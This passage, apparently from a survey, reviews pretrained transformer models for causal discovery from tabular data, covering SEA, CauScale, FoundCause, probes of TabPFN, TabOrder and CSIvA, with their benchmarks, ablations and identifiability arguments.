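Other models vary the same approach. *CDFM* (2026) also trains on a wide range of simulated mechanisms and treats the unknown mechanism as a hidden quantity to infer. *DCD-PFN* (2026) breaks the task into smaller ones. It first finds each variable's *Markov blanket*, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others irrelevant for predicting it, and then assembles the full graph from the pieces.

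## Does it help to give a transformer ready-made statistics?

TabCausal and Arrow start from the cells of a table, so they have to learn in training even how to tell whether two columns are related. Statisticians already have good measures of that, and some that also give some evidence of causal direction. Three pretrained models take such measures as input. SEA uses them in place of the raw table, while CauScale and FoundCause use them alongside it. CALM also starts from statistical test results, but it judges each pair of variables separately, whereas the other three consider all the pairs together.

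### Merging small graphs into a large one

Classical algorithms are fast and fairly reliable with a handful of variables, but slower and less reliable with a hundred. *Sample, estimate, aggregate* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2024) therefore runs them only on small groups of variables. Its model, SEA, repeatedly picks five variables, often favouring those that are strongly related, and runs FCI or GIES on 500 rows of those columns. A neural network then merges the resulting graphs, using one statistic for every pair of variables in the full table.

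In the paper's four-variable example of merging, the true graph is X→Z←Y with a further arrow Z→W, and PC analyses three variables at a time.

| Variables | PC's result |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | X→Z←Y |
| X, Y, W | X→W←Y |
| X, Z, W | X–Z–W |
| Y, Z, W | Y–Z–W |

The graph for X, Y and W is misleading because X and Y affect W only through Z, which was not in the group. The last two results show that the links between X and W and between Y and W disappear once Z is held fixed, so the merged graph omits them. The link between Z and W must then point to W under the same orientation rule that PC uses.

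Wu and colleagues prove that a network of this design can carry out such a merger if it receives correct graphs for every group of up to d + 2 variables, where d is the largest number of direct neighbours that any variable has. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but does not guarantee that training will find them. SEA does not meet the condition in practice. In a graph with 100 variables and 400 arrows, the average variable has eight neighbours, so the groups would need at least ten variables. SEA relies on training to compensate. Many of its simulated tables violate the assumptions of FCI and GIES, so the network can learn what mistakes these algorithms tend to make.

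Because the network receives graphs instead of rows, a user can change the algorithm that produces the graphs. Wu and colleagues tried this on linear tables with ten variables and non-Gaussian noise. They measured *mean average precision*, the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is 1 if every true arrow ranks above every false one. SEA scored 0.26, and replacing its usual algorithm with LiNGAM raised this to 0.52 without retraining. Fine-tuning the network to use a statistic that detects nonlinear relationships brought it to 0.76, compared with 0.34 for LiNGAM alone. But the researchers knew the noise was non-Gaussian, and someone with a real table would have to guess. On the Sachs protein measurements, the score ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 with changes of this kind.

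### What an inverse covariance matrix reveals

SEA's usual statistic for the full table is the *inverse covariance matrix*. The entry for two variables is zero exactly when their partial correlation, with all the other columns held fixed, is zero. In the earlier chain X→Z→Y, the entry for X and Y is correctly zero. In the collider X→Z←Y, their partial correlation is about −0.56, so the entry is nonzero even though no edge joins X and Y. The matrix is quick to compute, but it is an imperfect guide to the skeleton. Because it is symmetric, it also appears to contain no information about direction.

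Wu and colleagues blanked out each input of the trained network in turn. On linear tables with 100 variables and 400 arrows, blanking the partial graphs lowered mean average precision from 0.91 to 0.86, and blanking the inverse covariance lowered it to 0.05, about the level of chance. The network had never received blank inputs in training, which may have exaggerated both drops. The 0.86 is still surprisingly high, because the partial graphs were the obvious source of information about which way the arrows point.

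The diagonal of the matrix may explain this. Each diagonal entry is 1 divided by the variance left in a variable after predicting it from all the others. If Y = X + noise, and X and the noise both have a variance of 1, the diagonal entries are 2 for X and 1 for Y, so the cause has the larger entry. SEA computes the matrix without rescaling the columns, and its simulator keeps the noise variances within a factor of two of each other, so this clue is often available. In a real table the clue would mean little, because changing a variable's units changes its diagonal entry.

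SEA beat a simple baseline, which orders the columns by variance, in every synthetic setting in Wu and colleagues' main comparison. They take this as evidence that SEA does not simply exploit artefacts of the simulator. However, the baseline scored 0.80 on the linear tables above, so although SEA does more than sort the columns, it may still use the same kind of clue.

*CauScale* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the inverse covariance as input along with the raw table. One part of the network processes the cells, much as TabCausal does. Another stores a vector for each pair of variables, starting from the inverse covariance. The first part regularly passes a summary of each pair to the second, then averages the vectors of neighbouring rows, which halves its workload. This makes CauScale fast. It analysed tables with 1,000 variables in 0.83 seconds, while NOTEARS took about three hours.

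Peng and colleagues also retrained the model with every entry of the matrix replaced by 1. Accuracy fell, but by less than when they removed the whole part of the network that stores pairs. The network can apparently recover much of the matrix's information from the rows. In another test, they kept the trained model but estimated the matrix from only 10 rows instead of 500. With 100 variables, mean average precision fell only from 0.81 to 0.76, although ten rows provide very little information about the relations among 100 variables. With 1,000 variables, it fell from 0.65 to 0.33. CauScale had trained on graphs of at most 500 variables, so it depended more on the matrix when graphs were larger than those it had trained on.

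### How FoundCause uses 45 statistics

*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) takes the idea furthest. Ordinary software first calculates 45 statistics for every pair of variables. The model, developed at Amazon Web Services with about 139 million parameters, then alternates attention within rows and within columns, as TabCausal does.

Some of these statistics, such as correlation and partial correlation, are symmetric. Others depend on the order of the two variables. Chatterjee's coefficient, for example, measures how nearly one variable is a function of the other. If X is uniform between −1 and 1 and Y = X², the coefficient in a large sample is 1 for Y as a function of X, but only 0.25 for X as a function of Y, because each value of Y corresponds to two possible values of X. A few statistics are used to detect signs of colliders, and others, such as the number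 of rows, indicate how reliable the rest are.

Statistics like Chatterjee's coefficient can mislead. Suppose Y follows X exactly, but the table records X only to the nearest whole number. Y then determines the recorded value of X, but not the other way round, so the coefficient favours the wrong direction. To keep the network from relying on such artefacts, the simulator rounds one or two randomly chosen columns in 15 per cent of the training tables. It also adds other distortions, which usually affect causes and effects alike.

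The statistics enter the network in three places. In the attention steps, a small network turns the 45 numbers for each pair into adjustments to the attention weights, so a variable can draw more on some variables than on others. The statistics also go to the part that predicts arrows and the part that looks for hidden common causes.

FoundCause predicts whether an arrow exists separately from which way it points. Let zᵢ and zⱼ be the vectors that summarise two variables. The part that scores existence receives their sum, their product and the symmetric statistics, none of which change when the variables are swapped. The part that scores direction receives the difference zᵢ − zⱼ and the antisymmetric statistics, which change sign when the variables are swapped. A learned gate scales each of these statistics for each pair, so the network can rely on different statistics for different kinds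 of relationship. Another small network combines the two results into a score for the arrow.

FoundCause then revises the score for each pair over three rounds, using every possible third variable. Evidence for X→Z and Z→Y can explain why X and Y are related without a direct link. If X and Y both seem linked to Z but not to each other, signs that Z is a collider can settle the direction of both links. CALM has no comparable step, but unlike FoundCause, it removes loops from its final graph.

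Its separate output for hidden common causes uses eight learned vectors, each representing a possible hidden variable. The network estimates the probability Sᵢₖ that hidden variable k influences column i, and combines the estimates with the formula

Cᵢⱼ = 1 − Πₖ (1 − Sᵢₖ · Sⱼₖ)

If a hidden variable influences one column with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, the probability that the two columns share a cause is 0.72. A second hidden variable, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, raises this to about 0.78. The pairwise statistics then adjust the result.

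### Fourteen benchmarks

Blöbaum and colleagues compared FoundCause with 18 other methods on 14 datasets. Eight are simulated, mostly from published networks. The other six contain real measurements of proteins, a laboratory light tunnel and an online shop's software. GRaSP, the strongest classical method, searches for an order of the variables that yields a graph with few arrows. The table gives directed-edge F1, and its averages for the simulated and measured datasets are calculated from the published scores for each dataset. The last column is SHD divided by the number of variables.

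| Method | All 14 | 8 simulated | 6 measured | SHD per variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.531 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.875 |
| GRaSP | 0.516 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.380 |
| TabCausal, later version | 0.509 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.984 |
| GES | 0.505 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 1.414 |
| CDFM | 0.469 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 1.581 |
| CauScale | 0.365 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 1.191 |
| SEA | 0.311 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 1.755 |
| Correlation above 0.3 | 0.304 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 2.665 |

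FoundCause's lead in F1 comes entirely from the simulated tables. On the measured tables, it scored lower than both classical methods and two pretrained models that use no ready-made statistics. That ranking is uncertain because the six measured tables come from only three systems. FoundCause's overall lead over GRaSP is just as uncertain, because leaving out one simulated table, a nonlinear version of the protein network, would put GRaSP ahead by 0.526 to 0.511.

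SEA and CauScale did worse than simple correlation on the measured tables, so giving a network good statistics is not enough. Their networks still have to learn from simulations how to interpret those statistics, and SEA's matrix also depends on the units of the columns.

FoundCause had further advantages in this comparison. Blöbaum and colleagues averaged its predictions over ten passes, each with the columns shuffled and a random tenth of the rows left out, and discarded links that appeared in fewer than half of the passes. They state that they did this only for FoundCause. Averaging over subsamples often makes predictions more stable, so it could have helped GRaSP or TabCausal too. A lead of 0.015 is small enough for this difference in treatment to matter.

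The larger lead in SHD is partly due to how SHD counts errors. A link that GRaSP leaves undirected counts as one full error, while guessing its direction at random would add half an error on average. On a simulated network of *E. coli* genes, GRaSP found 66 of the 70 links, added one false link and left 25 undirected, for an SHD of 30. FoundCause found only 49 links, but its SHD was nearly as low, at 32.

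FoundCause failed most clearly on the observational protein measurements. It found 9 of the 17 accepted links and added no false ones, but it got the direction right for only one of the nine. Guessing would get four or five right on average.

### Removing one part at a time

Blöbaum and colleagues tested which parts of FoundCause matter by removing each one and retraining the model from scratch. This is better than blanking out an input of a trained network because the remaining parts can adapt.

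| Version | AUROC | Directed F1 | Skeleton F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.883 | 0.531 | 0.709 |
| No pairwise statistics | 0.690 | 0.169 | 0.299 |
| No antisymmetric statistics | 0.869 | 0.506 | 0.687 |
| No updates from third variables | 0.849 | 0.487 | 0.647 |
| No module for hidden causes | 0.873 | 0.571 | 0.715 |

Each version was trained only once. Two runs of the same design can differ because of random starting weights and random training tables, and the size of that difference is unknown without repeated runs. The drop from 0.531 to 0.169 is probably too large to come from this randomness alone. The other changes are between 0.025 and 0.044, and a change of 0.35 to 0.6 on a single benchmark would be enough to produce them.

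If the loss of 0.044 from removing the updates from third variables shows that they help, then the gain of 0.040 from removing the module for hidden causes shows that it hurts. The evidence that the updates help is somewhat stronger, because removing them lowered all three scores in the table, whereas removing the module slightly lowered AUROC. A model can rank arrows slightly worse and still score a higher F1 if more of its probabilities fall on the right side of the threshold. Blöbaum and colleagues had fixed the design before running these tests and kept the module. That was the right decision, because choosing the best version afterwards would have meant tuning the model on its own test data.

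The large drop shows that FoundCause depends on its ready-made statistics, but not that transformers in general need them. The version without them did worse at finding links than a simple correlation threshold, whereas TabCausal, which has never used such statistics, reached an F1 of about 0.5 on the same benchmarks. FoundCause trained on about four million new tables, while Arrow trained on more than 100 million. With more training, or settings chosen for working without the statistics, FoundCause's network might also have learned to extract the information from the rows.

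That dependence may also be a weakness. In another test, Blöbaum and colleagues deleted 30 per cent of the values in half of the columns, with the chance of deletion depending on the values in other columns. FoundCause's F1 fell to 0.341, the largest drop of any method. CDFM, which also accepts incomplete tables, scored 0.46 before and after. FoundCause's score may have fallen because selective deletion distorted the statistics, but the experiment did not test this.

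### Two columns and hidden causes

Tables with two columns test direction more purely, because no third variable can help. FoundCause chose the accepted direction for 78 of 102 Tübingen pairs, or 76.5 per cent. CDFM came second with 67.6 per cent. But many pairs come from the same source and are nearly duplicates, so the benchmark also gives each pair a weight. FoundCause's weighted accuracy was 68.4 per cent, slightly below the 69.8 per cent of SLOPPY, an older method designed for pairs. The weighted figure is the better guide to performance on an unfamiliar problem. With roughly 40 independent sources, its random error is about 7 percentage points, so the difference between the two methods is too small to show that either is better.

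The simulator also altered 35 per cent of its two-column training tables to resemble the Tübingen pairs, although the pairs themselves were excluded. These alterations treated the cause and the effect differently, contrary to the general rule. If they match how the real pairs were measured, they add useful knowledge about such data, but that knowledge may not carry over to other pairs. Blöbaum and colleagues tested their reduced models on the 14 larger tables and not on the Tübingen pairs, where the antisymmetric statistics should matter most.

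FoundCause's output for hidden common causes is much weaker. On tables from the training simulator, its F1 was 0.30, against 0.20 for FCI. When Blöbaum and colleagues hid influential variables in five published or adapted networks, FoundCause scored 0.15 and FCI 0.20. When they hid random variables in the 14 benchmarks, FoundCause scored 0.09 and FCI 0.06.

A control experiment explains much of the problem. Blöbaum and colleagues ran FoundCause on the complete benchmark tables, where each of those common causes had its own column. It still marked 19.0 per cent of pairs as sharing a hidden cause, compared with 19.2 per cent when the causes were hidden. The output may indicate that two variables have a common cause, but it does not show whether that cause is missing from the table, which is what an analyst mainly needs to know when deciding whether to collect another variable.

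### Inference or a weighting of evidence?

FoundCause seems to have learned mainly how to weigh statistics that researchers had already invented. That alone doesn't rule it out as causal inference, since PC also combines the results of existing tests. But PC's rules are proven to give the right equivalence class under stated assumptions. FoundCause learned its weights from simulated tables, so their value depends on how well those tables match the real one.

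Training a simpler classifier, such as gradient boosting, on the same 45 statistics would directly measure what the transformer adds. None of the 18 baselines does this. If the simpler model scored close to 0.531, most of the transformer's performance would be due to the statistics. If it scored far lower, the transformer would be adding accuracy by combining evidence across rows and variables.

A good weighting of the statistics would be useful in either case, because the network can adjust it for each pair. Ready-made statistics also give analysts something to check. One of FoundCause's 45 statistics compares how uncertain Y is given X with how uncertain X is given Y, using the original units. For a linear Gaussian pair, this difference depends only on the ratio of the two standard deviations, so converting Y from metres to centimetres changes it. If the predicted arrow flips after such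 a conversion, the analyst knows that the direction did not come from the causal mechanism.

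## Do models trained only to predict a column also learn causal structure?

TabCausal, Arrow and FoundCause were trained on simulated tables with the true graphs as the answers. TabPFN, a widely used transformer for predicting columns, was trained on similar tables but without the graphs. For *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Hollmann, Müller and colleagues generated about 100 million tables, each from a random SCM. For each table, the simulator picked some variables as features and another as the target, then hid the target's value in some rows for the network to predict. The target's position in the graph was random, so the features could include its effects as well as its causes.

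To use TabPFN on a real table, an analyst gives it rows with known targets, such as past patients with a diagnosis, and new rows without them. TabPFN predicts the missing targets in a single pass, without changing its weights. On classification tasks, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform an ensemble of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours.

TabPFN might have learned something about causes, because an SCM generated each of its training tables. Its training pushes it towards the Bayesian prediction, which averages over all the SCMs that could have produced the table, giving more weight to the more probable ones. One way to calculate that average is to work out the probable graphs first. But the training only rewards the final prediction, so the network may have learned to make it without representing a graph.

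### Why prediction does not need direction

In the chain X→Z→Y with correlations of 0.8 along each link, the best prediction of Z from the other two variables is about 0.49X + 0.49Y, which leaves an error variance of 0.22. The reversed chain and the fork X←Z→Y have the same correlations, so the same formula is best for them. A model can therefore predict Z as well as possible without having learned which of the three graphs is correct.

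The best predictors of a variable include its effects and the other causes of those effects. Suppose Y and W are independent, each with variance 1, and Z = Y + W + noise of variance 0.25. W alone does not help predict Y. Z alone reduces the error variance for Y from 1 to 0.56, and Z and W together reduce it to 0.20, because subtracting W from Z leaves only Y plus the noise.

A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of columns needed to predict it. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* that, under standard assumptions including faithfulness, the blanket consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. A model could identify the blanket perfectly without showing which of those columns cause the variable.

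TabPFN doesn't identify the Markov blanket perfectly. Wan and colleagues tested several predictors on 3,450 simulated tasks with 1,000 rows and 40 to 1,000 columns. When they gave TabPFN only the columns in the true Markov blanket, its error fell by a median of 12 per cent. The improvement was 35 per cent for ridge regression, which keeps every column, and 2 per cent for LASSO, which drops columns that seem unhelpful. So irrelevant columns still increase TabPFN's error somewhat, although no method could identify all of them from so few rows.

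TabPFN's internal vectors may still contain information about the causal graph. Finding it there would not show that TabPFN uses it to make predictions or can report a graph to a user.

### Reading a graph from TabPFN's internal vectors

Swelam and colleagues (2025), in *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?*, looked for causal information in TabPFN with a *probe*, a second model trained to extract information from the internal state of the first. They froze the weights of TabPFN version 2 and took the vectors it computed for each cell after four of its 12 layers. A trainable decoder then condensed these into a "parent" and a "child" vector for each variable and predicted whether each possible arrow exists, much as AVICI does.

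The decoder learned from 100,000 batches of 32 simulated tables with known graphs. In most tables, half of the rows came from interventions, marked with the same kind of flags as in TabCausal. The test used 500 new tables from the same simulator, each with 5 to 20 variables, 300 observational rows and 300 interventional rows.

The AUROC was close to AVICI's and higher than those of GIES, IGSP and DCDI, three methods that can use interventions, although DCDI ran on only 50 of the tables. Average precision, which penalises false arrows near the top of the ranking more heavily, fell as the number of variables grew, especially for dense graphs with arrows spread across many variables. Swelam and colleagues suggest this is because TabPFN learned to gather information about one target, not about relations among the other columns.

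The interventional rows make these results hard to interpret. Such rows can reveal the direction of an arrow even for a linear Gaussian pair, and Swelam and colleagues do not report separate results for purely observational tables. TabPFN's training had no intervention flags, so the decoder must have learned what the flags mean. Like CALM, the decoder was also trained on data similar to its test data, which gave it an advantage over older algorithms.

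### What the controls show

The decoder has 3.6 million adjustable weights, compared with about 2.4 million in the frozen part of TabPFN that it reads, so it could have learned causal discovery by itself. Swelam and colleagues therefore trained the decoder on three alternatives to TabPFN's normal vectors.

| Input to the decoder | What a lower score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Vectors from a TabPFN with random weights | TabPFN's training matters, not just its architecture |
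| Cell vectors from before TabPFN's first layer | TabPFN's layers do some useful work for the decoder |
| Vectors from a TabPFN fine-tuned to classify badly | The features that help prediction also help to recover the graph |

TabPFN's normal vectors gave better results than any of the controls, so its training does make the graph easier to recover, by putting some of the table's information about the graph into a more convenient form. The vectors cannot contain more of this information than the table does, because TabPFN computes them from the table.

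That form need not be causal. Suppose a frozen model only calculated the correlation between every pair of columns. A strong decoder could learn to apply something like PC's rules to those correlations, and it would do better than a decoder working from random vectors. Disrupting the correlation calculation would also lower the score. All three controls would therefore give the same results as they did for TabPFN, even though the frozen model did not represent causal direction.

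Two further comparisons would be more informative. One is to train the same decoder on a table of correlations and other simple statistics. The other is to use a much weaker decoder that could do little causal inference of its own. Swelam and colleagues tried removing the decoder and using TabPFN's own attention to gather the information, which gave the worst results of the designs they tested. They conclude that the decoder matters about as much as TabPFN's layers.

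They also compared vectors from different depths and found that layers 4 to 6 worked best. The decoder apparently had as many layers as the part of TabPFN it was reading, so the weaker results from the first layers may partly reflect a smaller decoder. Decoder size cannot explain why the last layers also did worse. Those layers plausibly did worse because they specialise in the final prediction and discard information about the rest of the table.

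### Attention from the target to its causes

Attention weights offer a more direct view of the model because reading them requires little or no additional training. In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) gave TabPFN v2 tables from 300 linear Gaussian and 300 nonlinear simulated systems, each with 5 to 12 variables. They measured the attention from the target column to each other column and checked whether the target's direct causes received the most. The table shows AUROC for the linear systems, with layers numbered from 0.

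| Layer | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Direct causes begin to stand out at layer 4, within the range where Swelam and colleagues' decoder worked best. By the last layer, a direct cause receives an average attention weight of 0.28, compared with 0.08 for an indirect cause or an unrelated variable. A cause receives about the same attention whether it raises or lowers the target.

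However, the target was always the last variable in the causal order, so it had no effects. Its Markov blanket therefore consisted only of its direct causes, and a model selecting the best predictors would have attended to the same columns as a model selecting causes. Ordinary regression also separates direct from indirect causes in this setting. In the chain X→Z→Y, regressing Y on X and Z gives Z a coefficient of 0.8 and X a coefficient of 0. The experiment would need targets with effects as well as causes to distinguish the two explanations.

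Attention among the other columns is a better test of whether TabPFN represents the whole graph, and the results are much weaker. Each layer has six attention heads, which calculate attention in parallel, and no head did much better than chance on average. A simple classifier that combined all six heads reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.68, with no improvement in later layers. Swelam and colleagues reported higher scores, but they used a far more powerful decoder and interventional data, so their results do not contradict these.

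### Does TabPFN use causal information?

A column can receive a lot of attention without affecting the prediction much. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, using TabPFN-2.5, whose regression model has 18 layers with three heads each. They removed heads one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. They also copied a head's output from a normal run into a run with corrupted inputs and measured how much of the original prediction this restored.

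In one task, the target was a × b + c, where a, b and c were independent features. Removing one head in the first layer shifted the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of removing either of the other two heads at any layer. Another head in the first layer had equally concentrated attention, but removing it had almost no effect. In a second task, with 50 features, the most important head had the same index but was in layer 16.

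Gupta and colleagues call their analysis causal because they intervene on parts of the network. It locates the heads that produce a prediction, but it does not test whether those heads distinguish causes from effects in the data, because every feature in both tasks was a direct cause of the target. The experiment does show why Li, Al Jorf and colleagues' attention weights are not enough to establish that TabPFN uses causal information. That would require removing the heads that attend to the causes and measuring how the predictions change.

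Li, Al Jorf and colleagues did intervene on attention in a different way, by adding a constant to the scores that set the target's attention weights on its known causes. A constant of 2 makes a cause's weight about 7.4 times larger relative to that of an unchanged column. They tested this in TabPFN v2 on 144 simulated systems, after an intervention on a variable that does not influence the target. AUROC rose by an average of 0.011 when the constant was chosen on a different kind of shift from the one in the test. Using a random causal graph instead of the true one did not produce the gain.

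The gain is small, but it suggests that TabPFN normally gives some weight to variables that are useful predictors but not causes. In a separate test with the steering strength fixed at 2, the gain was 0.021 with version 2 and only 0.003 with TabPFN-2.5. Changing the layers did not restore the effect.

The three-variable chain shows the advantage and the risk of using effects as predictors. The formula 0.49X + 0.49Y predicts Z with an error variance of 0.22, while the best prediction from its cause X alone has an error variance of 0.36. If the effect of Z on Y changes sign after the model has learned the formula, the formula's error variance rises to 1.17, which is worse than always guessing the average. The prediction from X alone is unaffected.

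In *Learning Causal Orderings for In-Context Tabular Prediction*, Xu, Mameche and Vreeken (2026) ran a nonlinear version of this test. They had TabPFN predict the middle variable of a chain from its cause and its effect. When they changed the mechanism behind the effect in half of the test rows, error rose for both TabPFN and XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. This shows that TabPFN was using the effect to predict the middle variable, rather than relying on the cause alone. Using the effect was reasonable given TabPFN's training, since the input gave no sign that the mechanism would change. The test cannot show whether TabPFN's internal vectors distinguish causes from effects.

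TabPFN also cannot output a graph. It outputs a probability distribution for the target column, and in Swelam and colleagues' experiment the trained decoder produced the arrows. *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (2026) describes TabPFN-CFM, a model designed to predict both the graph and the outcome. TabPFN-CFM did about as well as other models at observational prediction but better under interventions, as one would expect if ordinary prediction rarely requires causal structure.

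The evidence about layers and heads may not apply to the current TabPFN. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a redesigned network that compresses each row into a single vector before comparing rows. Its later layers have no separate vectors for the target and its causes, so researchers cannot repeat the attention measurement there in the same form.

### Learning an order without graph labels

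Xu and colleagues' own model, TabOrder, makes causal direction part of the prediction task. One half of the network orders the columns by giving each a score. The other half predicts each hidden cell using only the columns that come before that cell's column in the order. Training hides 20 per cent of the cells and teaches both halves together to give the hidden values a high probability. It never uses the true graph or the true order.

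TabOrder can learn direction because it assumes that each variable is a function of earlier ones plus Gaussian noise. If the second half could represent any distribution, every order would fit equally well.

Take Y = X² + N, where X is Gaussian with variance 1 and N is Gaussian with variance 0.25. If the model predicts X first, the variance is 1 for X and 0.25 for what remains of Y. If it predicts Y first, the variance is 2.25 for Y and still 1 for X, because positive and negative values of X are equally likely for any Y. The correct order, X first, has a log-likelihood about 1.1 higher per row. For a linear Gaussian pair, the two orders score equally, as they do under BIC.

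Xu and colleagues rely on an existing proof that the order with the least unexplained variance is correct, given enough data, when the functions are smooth and nonlinear and the noise is additive. They also prove that missing values can increase the difference between the two directions. TabOrder learns how much more uncertain a prediction becomes when an earlier column is missing. This favors the correct direction if the cause explains more of the effect, relative to the noise, than the effect explains of the cause, as it does in the example above.

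On simulated data with additive noise, the causal orders from TabOrder were about as accurate as those from algorithms designed to find them. On the main observational part of the Sachs protein data, its order had a divergence of about 0.21, the best of the methods tested. If that figure is the share of accepted causal arrows that point backwards in the order, a random order would average 0.5. The divergence was between 0.12 and 0.29 under most other experimental conditions, but higher when the experimenters had disturbed PKC, a protein that influences many of the others.

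TabOrder also depends on the order it infers. When Xu and colleagues replaced that order with incorrect ones, TabOrder predicted missing values less accurately, and its predictions got worse as the new order reversed more arrows. In the chain experiment, TabOrder stayed fairly accurate after the mechanism changed because the order prevented it from using the effect. When the mechanism doesn't change, the same restriction makes predictions less accurate, with an error variance of 0.36 instead of 0.22.

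An order still gives much less information than a graph. For the 11 Sachs proteins, it leaves 55 of the 110 possible arrows, while the accepted graph has about 20. Xu and colleagues choose among the remaining arrows with existing regression methods, which remove an arrow if the earlier column does not help predict the later one.

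## Is the learned behaviour causal inference or pattern matching?

TabOrder's assumption about noise is part of its design. The assumptions behind CSIvA, AVICI and TabCausal are instead in the simulators that produced their training tables, so it is harder to tell whether these models' predicted arrows follow from a reasonable assumption or from an accidental feature of the simulated data.

### The simulator's assumptions

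Bayes' rule gives the probability of a graph G once we have seen a table D:

P(G | D) = P(D | G) · P(G) / Σ P(D | G′) · P(G′)

The sum runs over every possible graph G′. For a model trained on simulations, P(G) is how often the simulator draws the graph G, and P(D | G) is how often it then produces the table D, averaged over the equations and noise distributions it might use. Calculating the sum directly is rarely practical, because the number of possible causal graphs grows from 25 for three variables to about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten, and each graph needs its own average over equations and noise distributions.

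A network can learn to output the posterior distribution over causal graphs given the data, P(G | D), without calculating it explicitly. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery* (Dhir, Ashman and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to give a high probability to the true graph behind each simulated table. The loss reaches its minimum only when the network's output equals P(G | D), yet each training step needs just one table and its graph. Stith and colleagues describe the same principle in prior-data fitted networks, the family that includes TabPFN.

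This guarantee assumes a large enough network and enough training, and it covers only tables that the simulator can produce. If every training table contains only straight-line relationships, the loss never penalises wrong predictions about curved ones.

For a linear Gaussian pair, it is easiest to compare the two directions by dividing one version of Bayes' rule by the other:

P(X→Y | D) / P(Y→X | D) = [P(D | X→Y) / P(D | Y→X)] × [P(X→Y) / P(Y→X)]

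Suppose the simulator chooses the direction with a fair coin, draws slopes and noise in the same way for both directions, and rescales each column to mean 0 and variance 1. The fair coin makes the last ratio 1. The other ratio is also 1, because after rescaling only the correlation describes the distribution, and any given correlation is equally likely in both directions. The ideal answer is therefore 0.5 for each direction, regardless of the number of rows. Stith and colleagues make the general point that only interventions can reduce this kind of uncertainty.

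If a network gives X→Y a probability of 0.9 here, something has gone wrong. The simulator may have been asymmetric, for instance because it usually put the cause in the first column, or the network may have learned a poor approximation to the right answer.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

*CDFM* includes a proof that no method can find the causal direction between two variables without assuming something about the mechanism. With height and weight, for example, each person's weight has a percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height and can serve as the noise term. Height and percentile together determine weight exactly, which gives a valid SCM in which height causes weight. Swapping the variables gives an equally valid SCM in which weight causes height. This works for any two continuous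 variables, and a similar result covers discrete ones.

One of the two equations may be very complicated, and methods that find causal direction rely on ruling such equations out. LiNGAM, for example, allows only linear equations. A pretrained model instead weights each kind of equation according to how often it appeared in the simulated training data.

*CDFM* also proves that, with unlimited data, the true graph becomes the most probable one if no other graph can produce the same distribution with any mechanism in the assumed set. Some of CDFM's own training data do not meet this condition, so the theorem does not cover them. The simulator allows linear equations and Gaussian noise, and generates categorical variables from tables of probabilities. Verma and Pearl's argument shows that both causal directions always fit when there are two such categorical variables.

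CDFM's outputs are not pure probabilities either, because its loss gives extra weight to true arrows, rewards a high F1 and usually penalises loops. If the loss weighted missed arrows three times as heavily as false ones, the weighted cross-entropy alone would be lowest at an output of 0.75 for each direction of a linear Gaussian pair, although the two directions cannot both be 75 per cent likely.

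### CSIvA within and beyond its training

Montagna and colleagues tested how closely CSIvA follows this theory. They used two-column tables that, in the main experiments, always had one arrow, so random guessing gets half the directions wrong. Some tables had linear equations, some had nonlinear equations with added noise, and some had *post-nonlinear* equations, which apply a further function, here a cube, after adding the noise. The researchers rescaled every column to the same variance to remove clues from the units. They trained each version of CSIvA three times, usually on 15,000 tables, and tested each network on 1,500 new ones.

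| Training tables | Test tables | Share of directions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism type | Same type and noise | Near 0 for most networks |
| One mechanism type | A different type | About 0.5 |
| One noise distribution | A different distribution | Varies unpredictably |
| A mix of mechanism types | Linear or nonlinear | About 0.2 |
| Six noise distributions | The same six | Below 0.1 for most |
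| Linear and nonlinear, Gaussian noise | Linear Gaussian | About 0.5 |
| Linear Gaussian only | Identifiable types | About 0.5 |

Lopez-Paz and colleagues hoped that learning from examples would greatly reduce the need to specify identifiability conditions in advance. Montagna and colleagues found that, for CSIvA, people still have to specify these conditions through their choice of training tables. The last row of the table shows an extreme case, in which the networks were trained on linear Gaussian tables. Such tables contain no information about causal direction, so the networks couldn't learn to infer it and guessed even on tables where it was identifiable.

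The results for unseen mechanisms do not distinguish inference from pattern matching, because classical algorithms fail in the same way. When Montagna and colleagues ran LiNGAM and three other algorithms on several kinds of data, each did worse where its own assumptions did not hold.

LiNGAM's theorem covers every non-Gaussian noise distribution, so a network that had learned LiNGAM's principle from one distribution should also succeed with others. CSIvA succeeded with unseen noise only some of the time, which suggests that it had often learned a narrower rule. Training on six distributions largely solved the problem, but the test used the same six. Montagna and colleagues point out that a simulator can never include every possible noise distribution, whereas many classical methods work with any noise but allow only a few kinds of equation.

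Networks trained on the wrong mechanism type had an error of about 0.5 on linear and nonlinear tables, and training on a mixture of types reduced this to about 0.2. Each mixture divided 15,000 training tables among two or three types. When Montagna and colleagues used 15,000 tables of each type, the mixed networks were about as accurate as the specialised ones. So the remaining error of 0.2 probably came more from limited training than from real ambiguity between the types. The evidence is not entirely consistent, though, because cutting the training set to 5,000 tables in another experiment made little difference.

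### Two causal models with identical data

Mixing types can create ambiguity when two of them produce the same data. Montagna and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Hoyer and colleagues. Let X and N be independent, each with the Gumbel density exp(−x − e^(−x)), which has a long right tail. Let X cause Y through Y = −X + N. This is a linear model with non-Gaussian noise, so LiNGAM can identify the causal direction.

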